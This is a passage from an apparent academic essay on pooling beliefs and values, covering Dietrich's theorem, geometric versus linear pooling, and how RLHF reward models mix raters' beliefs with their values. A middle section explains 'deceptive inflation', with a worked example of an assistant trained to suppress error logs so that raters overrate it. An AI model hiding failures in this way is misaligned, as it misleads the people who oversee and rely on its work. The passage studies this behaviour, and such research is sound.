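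| Probability that the road brings visitors | Before the study | After a favourable result |
|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Paul | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Average their current beliefs | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Average their first beliefs, then update | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Geometric pooling, in either order | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Geometric pooling gives the same result whether people update on the study before or after pooling, because the weights add up to one. If the study multiplies everyone's odds by 4, it also multiplies their weighted product by 4. Ines's odds rise from 4 to 16 and Paul's rise from 1/4 to 1, so the pooled odds are √(16 × 1) = 4, a probability of 0.80.

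The two linear results differ because a planner who averages first and updates later gives more weight to whoever predicted the study better. Ines gave a favourable result a probability of 0.68, while Paul gave it 0.32. Updating the average of their original beliefs gives the same answer as averaging their new beliefs with those weights, and 0.68 × 0.94 + 0.32 × 0.50 = 0.80. Critch and Russell's agent shifts weight between its principals in the same way. A planner who averages again after the study returns to equal weights and ignores who predicted it better.

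Such a planner can accept trades that might lose money but can't make any. Before the study, the planner would pay 80 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if the road brings visitors, with a full refund if the study is unfavourable. After a favourable study, the planner would sell the ticket for 72 cents. The planner therefore loses 8 cents if the study is favourable and breaks even if it isn't. Someone who controls the study could also influence the decision by choosing whether to publish it before or after the planner combines people's beliefs.

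A planner could avoid this by averaging people's beliefs once and then only updating that average. But the planner's belief would then depend on when the planner averaged, as well as on what people now think.

Dietrich shows the same failure in a version of the duel with three states. In state 1 the first man is stronger and would win. The second man would win in the other two, because he is stronger in state 2 and has a better weapon in state 3. The first man gives the three states probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, and he values winning at 1 and dying at −5. The second man gives them probabilities of 0.15, 0.15 and 0.70, and he values winning at 1 and dying at 0, because he is reckless. Both men then learn that there is no better weapon, which rules out state 3. The planner gives their values equal weight.

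| Planner's gain from the duel over no duel | Before the news | What Bayes' rule then implies | After pooling the updated beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pooling of beliefs | −0.75 | 0.08 | −0.19 |
| Geometric pooling of beliefs | −0.74 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The planner who averages beliefs should plan to allow the duel if there is no better weapon, but refuses to allow it when the time comes. The planner who pools geometrically carries out the plan. The example concerns only consistency, since neither planner considers the case for forbidding duels.

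### Dietrich's theorem

Dietrich considers rules that turn any combination of individual expected-utility preferences into a planner's expected-utility preference, and places three conditions on them:

- When everyone learns that some event is true, the planner's new preference is the old one updated by Bayes' rule.
- If everyone holds the same belief about every event, and everyone is indifferent between two acts, so is the planner.
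- Small changes in people's preferences cause only small changes in the planner's.

Suppose that there are at least three states, that people's values are fixed, and that everyone considers at least one state in common possible. Then a rule meets all three conditions if and only if

u₀ = a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ and p₀(s) = k × p₁(s)^w₁ × … × pₙ(s)^wₙ for every state s.

The weights w₁, …, wₙ are non-negative and add up to one, k rescales the probabilities to add up to one, and u₀ may also include a constant. The planner adds up people's utilities as in Harsanyi's theorem, possibly with negative weights on some of them, but takes a weighted geometric average of their probabilities.

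The part about beliefs follows from what happens when people learn that one of two states, s or t, is true. Each person's new belief depends only on the ratio between the probabilities they gave to s and t, so by the first condition, the planner's ratio can depend only on everyone's ratios. For each person and for the planner, the ratio of s to t is the ratio of s to any third state r multiplied by the ratio of r to t. Dietrich shows that the same function gives the planner's ratio from everyone's ratios for every pair of states. This function must therefore give the same result whether ratios are multiplied before or after it is applied. The only continuous functions that do so raise each person's ratio to a fixed power and multiply the results. The powers must add up to one because the planner has to share a belief that everyone holds.

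The argument fails with only two states, because there is no third state to compare them with. Any news then either rules out neither state or leaves only one, so averaging beliefs also meets the conditions. The bypass example has four states, because the road may or may not bring visitors and the study may or may not be favourable.

Dietrich's second condition is much weaker than the restricted Pareto condition, because it applies only when people agree about everything. It therefore doesn't cover the bet on a coin, the zoning rule and a new employer, to which both raters gave a 55% chance of winning despite their conflicting beliefs. If the raters consider the rule and the employer independent, geometric pooling gives a 66% chance that the rule cuts building and a 50% chance that the employer comes. The planner then gives the bet a 58% chance of winning, overruling the raters' unanimous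 estimate. Dietrich can reply that the raters' conflicting beliefs only happened to produce the same 55%.

The restricted condition requires linear pooling, while Bayes' rule requires geometric pooling. Dietrich conjectures that the only well-behaved rules that satisfy both copy one person's belief. Brandl's planner averages people's beliefs, so the planner will also violate Bayes' rule as people learn.

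### What geometric pooling costs

Probabilities of 0 solved the urn example, but they can cause trouble elsewhere. If one person with positive weight gives a state a probability of 0, the planner must too, however confident everyone else is in that state. This was right in the urn example because each person had seen the ball that ruled out a state. It would be wrong if the person were merely stubborn, and no later evidence could correct the planner's 0. If every state gets a 0 from at least one such person, the formula gives no answer. Dietrich excludes this case because a rational person never rules out the truth, but that is a strong assumption about real people.

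Probabilities near zero also have a large effect on the geometric pool. Suppose nine people give an event a probability of 0.9 and one gives it one in a million. With equal weights, the average is 0.81 but the geometric pool is 0.64. Critch and Russell's agent takes influence away from a principal who was certain of something false, while geometric pooling lets that person force the pooled probability of the truth to zero.

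The result can also depend on how finely the planner describes the states. Geometric pooling gave the zoning rule a 66% chance of cutting building. Now suppose the rule could do this through higher fees or slower permits. Rater 1 is 99% sure that any cut would come from fees, and rater 2 is 99% sure it would come from permits.

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Geometric pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less building, through fees | 0.891 | 0.003 | 0.14 |
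| Less building, through permits | 0.009 | 0.297 | 0.14 |
| More building | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.72 |

The planner's probability of less building is now 28%, lower than either rater's, although neither rater has changed their mind about it. Using the raters' average values, the planner switches from response b to response a. Averaging the raters' probabilities gives 60% under both descriptions. Dietrich accepts that this is an advantage of linear pooling, but argues that people's beliefs often change when they consider a more detailed set of possibilities, so the average may not stay at 60% in practice.

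In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) explain where this stability comes from. When there are more than two states, linear pooling is the only method that preserves unanimous beliefs and bases the group's probability for each event solely on people's probabilities for that event. With linear pooling, nobody can change the group's forecast by adding unrelated questions to the list. Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling can be a fair way to represent a group's opinions but is a poor way to combine its evidence.

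They defend geometric pooling only for people who have the same information and interpret it differently. When people have different information, it can be a mistake for the group to adopt a probability even if everyone agrees on it. Suppose three climate experts each assign a claim a probability of 0.5, and each moves to 0.9 after reading a different study. Each study multiplied the odds by 9. If the studies are independent given the true answer, together they multiply the odds by 729, and the group's probability should be above 0.998. If all three experts had instead read the same study, the group should stay at 0.9.

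Dietrich and List call the rule for separate evidence *multiplicative pooling*. It multiplies people's probabilities without the fractional powers and then adjusts for what they believed beforehand. The rule can fail when applied to too coarse a description. In the urn example, both people report 0.1 for "even" and 0.9 for "odd". Multiplying their reports gives E a probability of about 0.01, although E is certain.

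Multiplying also counts evidence twice if people consult each other more than once. Pettigrew and Weisberg imagine two people trying to find out how biased a coin is. Each tosses it once, they pool their beliefs, and then they toss and pool again. If one sees heads then tails and the other sees tails twice, they have seen one head in four tosses. But after two rounds of multiplicative pooling, their beliefs match a record of two heads in six, because the first two tosses count twice. Geometric pooling keeps the proportion right but treats the sample as smaller than it is, half its real size with two people and a fiftieth with 50. If one person sees 70 heads in 100 tosses and the other sees 30 in a different 100, they end up as if they had seen 50 in 100 rather than 100 in 200.

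Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, give a reason to multiply probabilities anyway. When revising one opinion changes a person's other opinions, multiplicative pooling is the only standard rule under which the order of consulting people never matters.

Unequal weights can correct for shared evidence only if the planner knows which evidence each person used. Suppose nine people put the chance that a rule will cut building at 0.2 because they all read the same newspaper article, and a tenth puts it at 0.8 after studying building permits. Equal weights give a geometric pool of 0.25. If the planner instead splits the weight equally between the article and the permits, the pool is 0.50. The ten probabilities are the same in both calculations, so the planner has to ask people for their sources as well as their probabilities.

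## What a rater's comparison reveals about beliefs and values

A developer who trains an AI system on raters' comparisons usually doesn't know the raters' probabilities or what they are based on, and has to work out what the system should do from the raters' choices alone.

A response that gives advice is an act, because what happens when someone follows it depends on which state is true. A rater who maximises expected utility prefers response a to response b if EU(a) − EU(b) is positive, with both terms calculated from the rater's own belief. People don't always choose the same way twice, so the usual model gives the probability of choosing a as

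1 / (1 + e^(−β[EU(a) − EU(b)])).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with one rater's expected utilities in place of the scores. The number β measures how closely the rater's choices follow those utilities. If β is near zero, the rater chooses almost at random, and if it is very large, the rater almost always picks the response with the higher expected utility. The examples below use β = 1 unless they give another value.

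### Different beliefs and values behind the same choice

In the zoning question, the gain from choosing a over b is (2P(E) − 1)v, where v is the value of less building over more. A rater's choice depends only on this product, and many pairs of P(E) and v give the same one.

| P(E) | v | Gain from a over b | How often the rater chooses a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 69% |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 | 69% |
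| 0.1 | −1 | −0.8 × (−1) = 0.8 | 69% |

Asking the same question a thousand times would measure the 0.8 precisely but would not distinguish these raters. For every belief except one half, some value of v gives a gain of 0.8, so we can't even tell whether the rater wants more building or less.

Other comparisons can sometimes separate the two factors. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a rater who wants a robot on a grid to reach some treasure quickly, where each step lowers the reward by 1. The rater compares two clips. In clip A the robot takes one step to the left, and in clip B it takes two steps the other way. The rater prefers A if they think the left edge of the grid connects to the right edge, and B if they think the left side is a dead end. Suppose the left side is a dead end but the rater thinks the edges connect. An agent that knows the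 grid and assumes the rater does too will conclude that the rater likes the left side for its own sake.

Marklund and Van Roy avoid this mistake by scoring a clip as the rewards collected during it plus the rater's estimate of what will follow from its final position. The estimate can be wrong. They prove that any rewards and estimates that fit all of a rater's preferences between clips also recover the rater's goals, provided that those preferences match how the rater imagines each clip continuing and that the starting point makes no difference in the very long run. It helps that two clips can end in the same position, because the estimates then cancel and the choice between the clips depends only on the rewards.

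Comparisons of zoning advice don't help the developer in this way, because the response ends before anyone has built anything. Apart from matters such as tone, its value to the rater depends on what they expect to follow, so the rater is comparing forecasts. The theorem's data cover every possible clip, and so provide far more information than a set of choices between finished answers.

A rater's forecast can also concern the AI system's abilities. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) considers raters in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) who judge an action by what they think the agent will do next. Such a rater may prefer a longer route because the agent seems likely to drive badly on the shorter one. A developer who assumes that the rater expects perfect driving would wrongly conclude that the rater likes longer routes.

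### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, developed a formal model for raters who cannot observe everything an AI system did. The rater sees an observation o, such as a log file, and assigns a probability B(s | o) to each sequence of states s that might lie behind it. If G(s) is what s is worth to the rater, the observation is worth

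sum over s of B(s | o)G(s).

This is the expected utility of an act, and the rater compares two observations by the noisy rule above. But the standard training procedure treats the rater as having seen s itself. If each sequence produces only one observation and there are enough comparisons, the procedure scores s by the utility the rater expects after seeing its observation, regardless of the actual utility of s.

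In one of their examples, an AI assistant that can suppress error messages installs software, and the rater reads the log. We can add illustrative numbers. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time, success is worth 6, a failure the user knows about is worth −4, and one the user doesn't know about is worth −5. A rater who sees an empty log thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the assistant never tried, which is worth 0. So the empty log looks worth −0.5 to the rater.

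| What the assistant does | Log after success | Log after failure | Real expected value | Expected value as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installs, shows errors | success message | error message | 1 | 1 |
| Installs, hides errors | success message | empty | 0.5 | 2.75 |
| Does nothing | – | empty | 0 | −0.5 |

Training on this rater's choices teaches the assistant to hide errors. The rater's values are fine, but the rater's belief about empty logs is wrong for this assistant. If the rater put the chance of a hidden failure above 80%, showing the errors would score higher.

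Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. Compared with the best policy, the trained one makes the rater overestimate it more, and looks better as a result. The opposite fault is *overjustification*, in which the system reduces the rater's underestimation at a real cost. For example, a suspicious rater may drive an assistant to produce long logs that the user doesn't want. They prove that whenever training leads to a policy that isn't really optimal, and the really optimal policies don't look optimal, at least one of these faults must occur. The reason is an identity:

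how good a policy looks = how good it is + average overestimation − average underestimation.

The trained policy looks better than the best policy but is worse, so the last two terms must together be larger for it. This means the rater overestimates it more, or underestimates it less, than the best policy. The gap would vanish if the rater knew exactly how the system behaves and updated on the log by Bayes' rule, but Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic.

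A developer who knew the rater's belief could try to correct for it. Lang and colleagues prove that the choices then determine G up to a constant and a remainder they call the *ambiguity*, meaning differences in value that disappear when the rater averages over what might have happened. In the zoning example, someone who knows that P(E) is 0.9 can divide the gain of 0.8 by 0.8 and find that v is 1. But if P(E) is 0.5, the gain is 0 for every v, so the choices contain no information about v, even for a developer who knows the belief exactly. Similarly, the assistant's success message is the same whether or not it was set to hide errors, so comparisons can't determine separate values for the two kinds of success. A reward function that puts an enormous value on success with errors hidden fits the data perfectly.

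When there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed belief causes only a small error in the inferred values, but how small the first error must be depends on the case. Correcting for beliefs is least reliable for raters who are nearly undecided about the facts. Suppose a rater's probability for E is 0.55 and v is 8, so that the gain is again 0.8. A developer who assumes the probability is 0.45 will infer that v is −8.

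Nobody has a belief about every detail of a long computer session, so Lang and colleagues suggested modelling only the rater's expectations about features that matter to them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops this idea. For each thing the rater might see, a belief model specifies how much of each valued feature the rater expects. The developer then attributes the rater's choice to the behaviour the rater believed had occurred. Since nobody will know the true belief model exactly, developers can use a broader model that covers it. The broader model fits more combinations of belief and value, however, so developers need more varied comparisons to tell them apart. Lang and Forré also make a preliminary proposal to adapt a large AI model so that its internal representations mimic what human evaluators believe.

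The 2024 paper assumes a single rater. When there are several, assuming that they all hold the same belief can be worse than not correcting for beliefs at all. Suppose a developer sees that both zoning raters prefer a by 0.8, and assumes that each holds their average probability of 0.6. The developer would then infer that they value less building at 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, when their real values average −0.5.

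### A pooled reward model for the two raters

Most developers don't make this correction and instead fit one score per response to all raters' comparisons together. Rater 1 and rater 2 each choose response a 69% of the time, so the pooled rate is also 69%, and the fitted model scores a higher by ln(0.69/0.31) = 0.8.

Checks on the quality of the data would find nothing unusual. If each rater judges the pair once, they agree with probability 0.69² + 0.31² = 57%, and a single rater who judged it twice would be consistent equally often. Two people who shared the same belief and values, and expected a gain of 0.8, would produce the same figures, so the data cannot reveal the raters' conflict over what the town should be like.

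*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. Its examples include a rater's identity and income, and a rater's factual beliefs also fit the definition. The paper proves that if raters compare randomly selected pairs of responses, the fitted model ranks responses by their *Borda count*, the average probability that a response beats the others.

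The Borda ranking can differ from the ranking by average expected utility. The four zoning raters, one for each combination of beliefs and values, gain 0.8, 0.8, −1.6 and −0.4 from a, an average of −0.1. They choose a with probabilities of 69%, 69%, 17% and 40%, an average of 48.7%, so the fitted gap is only −0.05. The fitted gap has the right sign here, but strong preferences count for less than their full size, as in the earlier example from Aouad and colleagues.

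The ranking can even depend on which responses the developer happens to show. In an example from Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, two equally common types of rater value three responses differently:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

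Response 2 beats response 1 in 50.2% of comparisons, but response 1 beats response 3 more often than response 2 does (57% against 52%). Response 2 ranks first when response 3 makes up 2% of the responses shown, but response 1 does when response 3 makes up 4%, even with unlimited data. The two types of rater might want different things, or they might want the same thing and expect different results.

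Shirali and colleagues show that nobody can recover the average reward from anonymous comparisons, though pairing each comparison with another by the same person allows an approximate correction. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that once the developer drops raters' identities, infinitely many mixtures of individual preferences fit the same choice frequencies. So the developer can't tell from the data who chose what, and even knowing that wouldn't separate what each person believed from what they wanted.

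### Raters who disagree only about facts

Suppose five raters each value a true response to a question at 1 and a false one at 0. They compare two responses, one that asserts a claim and one that denies it. Three raters give the claim a probability of 0.6, and two, who know the subject better, give it 0.05. If each rater picks the response they think is more likely to be true, the assertion wins 60% of the comparisons and leads by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 points. With the light penalty weight of 0.1 from earlier, this lead multiplies the odds that the trained system asserts the claim by nearly 60.

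The raters' average probability for the claim is 0.38, and geometric pooling gives 0.28. If the five raters had started from even odds and each studied separate evidence, multiplying their odds would give a probability below 0.01. All three methods make the claim more likely false than true, although the pooled comparisons support it.

The problem comes from the comparisons rather than the impossibility theorems. Because these raters share their values, a planner with their average belief would respect every preference they have in common. But the comparisons don't record the confidence levels needed to calculate that average, since a rater who is 60% sure and a rater who is 95% sure each contribute one choice.

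Noise in the raters' choices can restore some of this information. With β = 1, the three uncertain raters choose the assertion 55% of the time and the two confident ones 29% of the time. Overall, the raters choose it 45% of the time, so the fitted model correctly prefers the denial. The assertion wins only if β is above about 8, when the uncertain raters choose it more than 83% of the time. In this example, a developer who gets raters to choose more consistently can make the result less accurate.

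Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, observe that the standard fitting method suits people whose preferences are noisy estimates of one truth better than people who legitimately differ in their values. The five raters are estimating one truth, but their errors aren't the uniform noise that the model assumes. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020), in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, showed that with several responses, the fitted model can depart from the majority. But nothing guarantees that it does so when the majority is wrong.

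A common criticism of pooled reward models is that they suppress minorities. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that disagreement can come from ambiguity, interpretation or plural values as well as error, and that pooling determines which interpretations the system can still learn. Halpern and colleagues address the problem by training several reward models, so that the share preferring each response matches the share of raters who prefer it. The system could then use one of these models, picked at random, for each conversation. This is reasonable for representing different tastes in poetry, but on the five raters' question the system would assert the claim in 60% of conversations and deny it in the rest. A method that uses only the raters' choices can't distinguish questions of fact from questions of taste.

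### The theorems' premises in practice

The theorems of Hylland and Zeckhauser and of Mongin apply to people and planners who satisfy strict conditions, which raters and reward models may not satisfy.

Raters almost certainly don't maximise expected utility. Lang and colleagues say that the noisy version of the assumption is false, and defend it as an optimistic simplification. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that raters' answers often reflect no real preference, which developers could detect by checking whether people answer consistently. If so, the planner has no preference to respect in those cases, and the theorems don't apply. But this avoids the theorems only for choices that raters made more or less at random. Someone who cares about their town and has a definite opinion about the zoning rule has the kind of preference that concerned Mongin, even if it violates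 Savage's axioms in places.

Many raters aren't expressing their own values, since a developer may give them a written policy on what makes a good response. Lang and colleagues mention this as one justification for assuming a single rater with fixed values. If raters apply the same policy in the same way, they differ only in their beliefs, like the five raters above, and the conflict doesn't arise. This is probably the best way for developers to avoid the theorems' conclusions, although a policy can't settle every question of value that a zoning dispute raises.

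The theorems also assume that people have preferences over every possible act, while raters compare only a few responses. If a and b are the only options, a planner with a probability of 0.6 can agree with the raters by assigning any positive value to less building. The earlier proof used bets on a spinner to rule out this planner, but developers don't ask raters to compare such bets with zoning advice. A compromise that fits the recorded pairs may still override people's shared preferences elsewhere, which matters because the developer wants a system that behaves well on questions no rater has seen.

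A reward model has no beliefs in the sense the theorems require. It gives each response a score, which doesn't have to be expressed as a probability times a value. This lets a model that scores only responses respect unanimity without contradiction, because we can treat the responses themselves as the outcomes. A system that gives response a 70% of the time and response b 30% of the time is then running a lottery whose odds nobody disputes. Each rater's expected utility for a response is a number attached to an outcome, so Harsanyi's theorem applies, and the planner should maximise a weighted sum of these numbers.

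Aouad and colleagues justify an unweighted sum by adding the condition that the planner treats users symmetrically. Shirali and colleagues reach a similar formula by a different argument. A rater's choices reveal only the gaps between their scores, so adding a constant to all of one rater's scores doesn't affect their choices. But it can change which option is chosen by a rule such as "maximise the score of the worst-off rater". Under mild conditions, only weighted sums avoid this.

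The resulting planner is the ex ante planner, with the same faults. If the two duellists were raters, it would reward advice to fight.

Developers don't explicitly require unanimity, and whether a fitted model satisfies it depends on the model. If every rater gives response x a higher expected utility than y, every rater is also more likely to choose x over any third response than to choose y over it. Averaging across raters keeps this order, so x has the higher Borda count, provided that x and y are compared with the same alternatives equally often. A model that can give any response any score will therefore rank x above y.

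Ge and colleagues prove that this can fail when the score must be a weighted sum of a response's features. Suppose the features are length and warmth. Two thirds of raters like both equally, and the rest dislike length and don't care about warmth. They compare three responses:

| | Length | Warmth | Majority's value | Minority's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
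| Third | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two groups of raters rank the three responses in opposite orders. The best-fitting scores are evenly spaced and follow the majority's order, and the only weights that produce them put everything on length and nothing on warmth. If we add a near-copy of each response, and the copy of the third is slightly shorter and warmer by twice as much, both groups prefer this copy to the original. The model scores the original higher because it is longer. Fitting the large disagreements fixes both of the model's weights, so they can't also be adjusted to fit a small point on which everyone agrees.

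Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, found similar failures in more flexible models, including scores that are polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks. For weighted sums, they recover unanimity in an idealised case where the comparisons are spread evenly over all directions in which responses can differ. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers an algorithm for weighted sums that violates unanimity less often than the standard method. Hollender and Kraiczy also note that full agreement becomes unlikely with many raters, so they apply the unanimity condition to a few written principles instead, such as helpfulness and honesty. These failures have nothing to do with beliefs. Developers can reduce them with better models and data, but that won't reduce the conflict that Mongin described.

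### When the AI system has its own beliefs

The conflict returns once an AI system reasons from values and facts instead of scoring whole responses. Developers have good reasons to want this. In an example from Marklund and Van Roy, someone comparing clips of chess games often prefers those in which the opponent loses the queen. This person wants to win, so a strong chess program should learn that goal and judge for itself when the queen matters. The same applies to a system that knows more than its raters about medicine or zoning.

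Such a system is an ex post planner. Whenever its own forecast gives E a probability above one half, it will advise against the rule that both zoning raters support, even if it has learned their values correctly and averaged them. That advice may be right, but the raters' agreement doesn't support it. If the system adopts a forecast strictly between the raters' own, then by the theorems there will be some set of options on which it overrules them, whatever values it learns.

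The system can also overrule the raters by mistake. Suppose a developer infers from their choices that less building is worth 4, as in the case where both raters were assumed to hold a probability of 0.6. The system then forecasts that E has a probability of only 0.2 and calculates that a is worse than b by 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. It advises against the rule because the rule won't deliver the reduction in building that people want. With the same forecast and the raters' real average values, it would have favored the rule by 0.3.

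A system that never makes a forecast has a related problem when the facts change after training. In the PRISM comparison, the rater preferred the response that named Cyril Ramaphosa as South Africa's president. When someone else takes office, that comparison will still favour his name, because the reward model recorded only the rater's choice, not their wish for a correct answer.

The zoning scores become outdated if the town tries the rule and everyone learns whether it cuts building. If it does, rater 1 gains 1 from response a and rater 2 loses 2. They now choose a 73% and 12% of the time, respectively, and a reward model fitted to new comparisons scores b 0.3 higher than a. If the rule increases building, rater 1 loses 1 from a and rater 2 gains 2, so the new model scores a 0.3 higher. The old model scored a 0.8 higher, which is too much if the rule increases building and the wrong direction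 if it cuts building.

The old score also can't be a sensible average over the two possibilities. An expected-utility planner's gain before the news is the probability-weighted average of its gains after it, and no probability of E makes 0.8 an average of −0.3 and 0.3. So a reward model that predicted raters' choices perfectly, both before and after the news, would still not behave like a planner with one belief and one set of values. This causes no trouble while the system answers only one question at a time. But an agent deciding whether to act now or wait for the results of a trial has to compare the two situations, which requires a probability of E that the raters' choices don't provide.

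## Evidence that raters' factual beliefs change their feedback

A rater's choice depends on a belief multiplied by a value, so to show that beliefs matter, an experimenter has to change or measure one while the other stays fixed. Few studies of AI feedback do this. The most direct attempt changed people's beliefs about an AI agent's abilities, not their beliefs about the world.

### What raters expect of a self-driving car

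Dandekar and colleagues, in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, recruited 259 people to compare videos of a simulated self-driving car and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group first watched the car obey the traffic laws and overtake a slower vehicle. Another watched it drift across lanes and crash. The control group watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair showed the car driving legally along the same path, but in one it drove faster, in a way that would be dangerous if it made a mistake. Someone who expects mistakes has a reason to prefer the slower clip, however much they value their time.

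The experimenters dropped participants who failed attention checks, which left 146, and then removed eight at random so that each group had 46. They analysed only the answers these 138 people gave with extremely high confidence, and averaged those answers for each person.

| Groups compared | p-value |
|---|---|
| Crash video and safe video | 0.015 |
| Crash video and no video | 0.229 |
| Safe video and no video | 0.847 |

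The people who saw the crash preferred the cautious clips more strongly than those who saw the safe drive. The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31: if we pick one person at random from each group, the one who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely to have given the more cautious answers than the less cautious ones. Neither group differed significantly from people who saw no video. The study therefore shows that two contrasting videos can lead raters to give different feedback, but not how much ordinary raters' expectations distort theirs.

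The videos may also have changed more than participants' beliefs. After watching, participants wrote down which skills the car should learn, and GPT-4 scored their answers for safety from 1 to 10. Scores were lower in the crash group, which fits a change in belief. But watching a crash can also make people care more about safety for a while, and they would then write more about it. Random assignment rules out differences in values that existed before the videos, but not differences the videos caused. The confidence filter is another weakness, because if a video affected how sure people felt, discarding the less confident answers could create or hide a difference between the groups.

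Dandekar and colleagues separated raters' beliefs from their preferences in a simulation. An agent had to cross a seven-by-seven grid to a goal while avoiding two cliff squares, and at each step it moved at random with some fixed probability. The simulated raters had the same preferences and differed only in how often they assumed the agent moved at random when they compared its routes. The table gives the trained agent's average return, where higher is better.

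| Error rate the raters assumed | True rate 0 | True rate 0.1 | True rate 0.3 | True rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **7.92** | **3.11** | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | **−3.70** | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | **−7.36** |

In three of the four columns, the agent did best with raters who knew its true error rate. The exception was the agent with a true rate of 0.1, which did best with raters who thought it perfect. Raters who thought a clumsy agent was precise taught it to walk beside the cliffs, and it often fell off. But larger mistakes about the error rate didn't always do more harm. When the agent never erred, it did better with raters who assumed a rate of 0.5 than with those who assumed 0.3.

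### Doctors who judge the same medical answers

Doctors who assess medical AI share the broad goal of patient health, so their disagreements should mostly be about facts. They disagree fairly often. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), physicians agreed with each other's scores 77% of the time on one set of cases and 88% on another.

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) looked for the causes of disagreement among physicians. HealthBench is a public test of how well AI systems answer health questions. Its data include 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, each recording whether a response met a given criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases.

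A separate panel of physicians had already marked why some of the questions were uncertain, and this turned out to matter.

| Kind of question | Cases on which physicians split |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Missing information multiplied the odds that physicians disagreed by about 2.5, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Perhaps physicians who know that a question is open agree that a good response should admit it. But when a patient's message omits something important, each physician has to guess. For example, one may assume that the patient could be pregnant and mark a drug recommendation as unsafe, while another assumes she isn't and accepts it.

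That explanation attributes the disagreement to differing beliefs, but we can't check it because the data don't include the physicians' assumptions. HealthBench attributes disagreement to several causes, including perceived severity, which is a belief, and risk tolerance, which is a value. Either could lead a physician to mark "met" or "not met". The kind of question also explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

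Much of the remaining disagreement may come from physicians' own inconsistency. Only two physicians judged the response in 94% of cases, and none judged the same case twice, so the study couldn't measure this directly. When other researchers gave pathologists the same breast biopsies twice, the pathologists repeated their own diagnosis for only 53% of the borderline samples. Borgohain and Mariathas also found no sign that physicians agreed more within their own specialty, but this was a weak test of expertise because they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician judged.

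### Political leaning and judgements of fact

People's politics are a rough guide to their values, so if their factual judgements follow political lines, their beliefs and values are correlated, as they were for the two zoning raters. Wishful thinking would be enough to produce a case like that one, because raters who want different outcomes will both support the rule if each expects it to produce the outcome they want.

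Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, studied Community Notes, the system on the social network X in which users write short corrections to misleading posts and rate each other's corrections. For three months they ran an AI system that wrote notes of its own. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people had written, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters. A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. Their statistical model implies these average scores:

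| Raters | Notes by people | Notes by the AI system | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 0.754 | 0.849 | 0.095 |
| Neutral | 0.785 | 0.883 | 0.098 |
| Right-leaning | 0.726 | 0.738 | 0.012 |

Left-leaning and neutral raters clearly preferred the AI system's notes, while right-leaning raters saw little difference. The raters were judging factual corrections, but they answered a question about helpfulness. A right-leaning rater who marks a note as unhelpful may think it is false, or may accept it and still think the post didn't need correcting. X also infers each rater's leaning from their past ratings rather than asking about their politics, so the groups' ratings are bound to differ somewhat.

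X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. This is a sensible safeguard against one camp outvoting the other. But the rule doesn't depend on why they agree, so it offers no protection against spurious unanimity.

Other studies asked participants whether a claim was accurate, so values should affect the answer only by influencing the belief itself. Their results are mixed. In *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025), liberal participants rated real news as more accurate than conservatives did, and fake news as less accurate. Liberals also rated pro-liberal news as more accurate than pro-conservative news, by a similar margin whether the news was real or fake. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025), a headline's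 political alignment had a highly significant effect on how accurate it seemed (F = 186). But even a slight effect can be highly significant with more than 15,000 ratings, and the figures imply that alignment accounts for only about 1% of the variation that the other factors leave unexplained.

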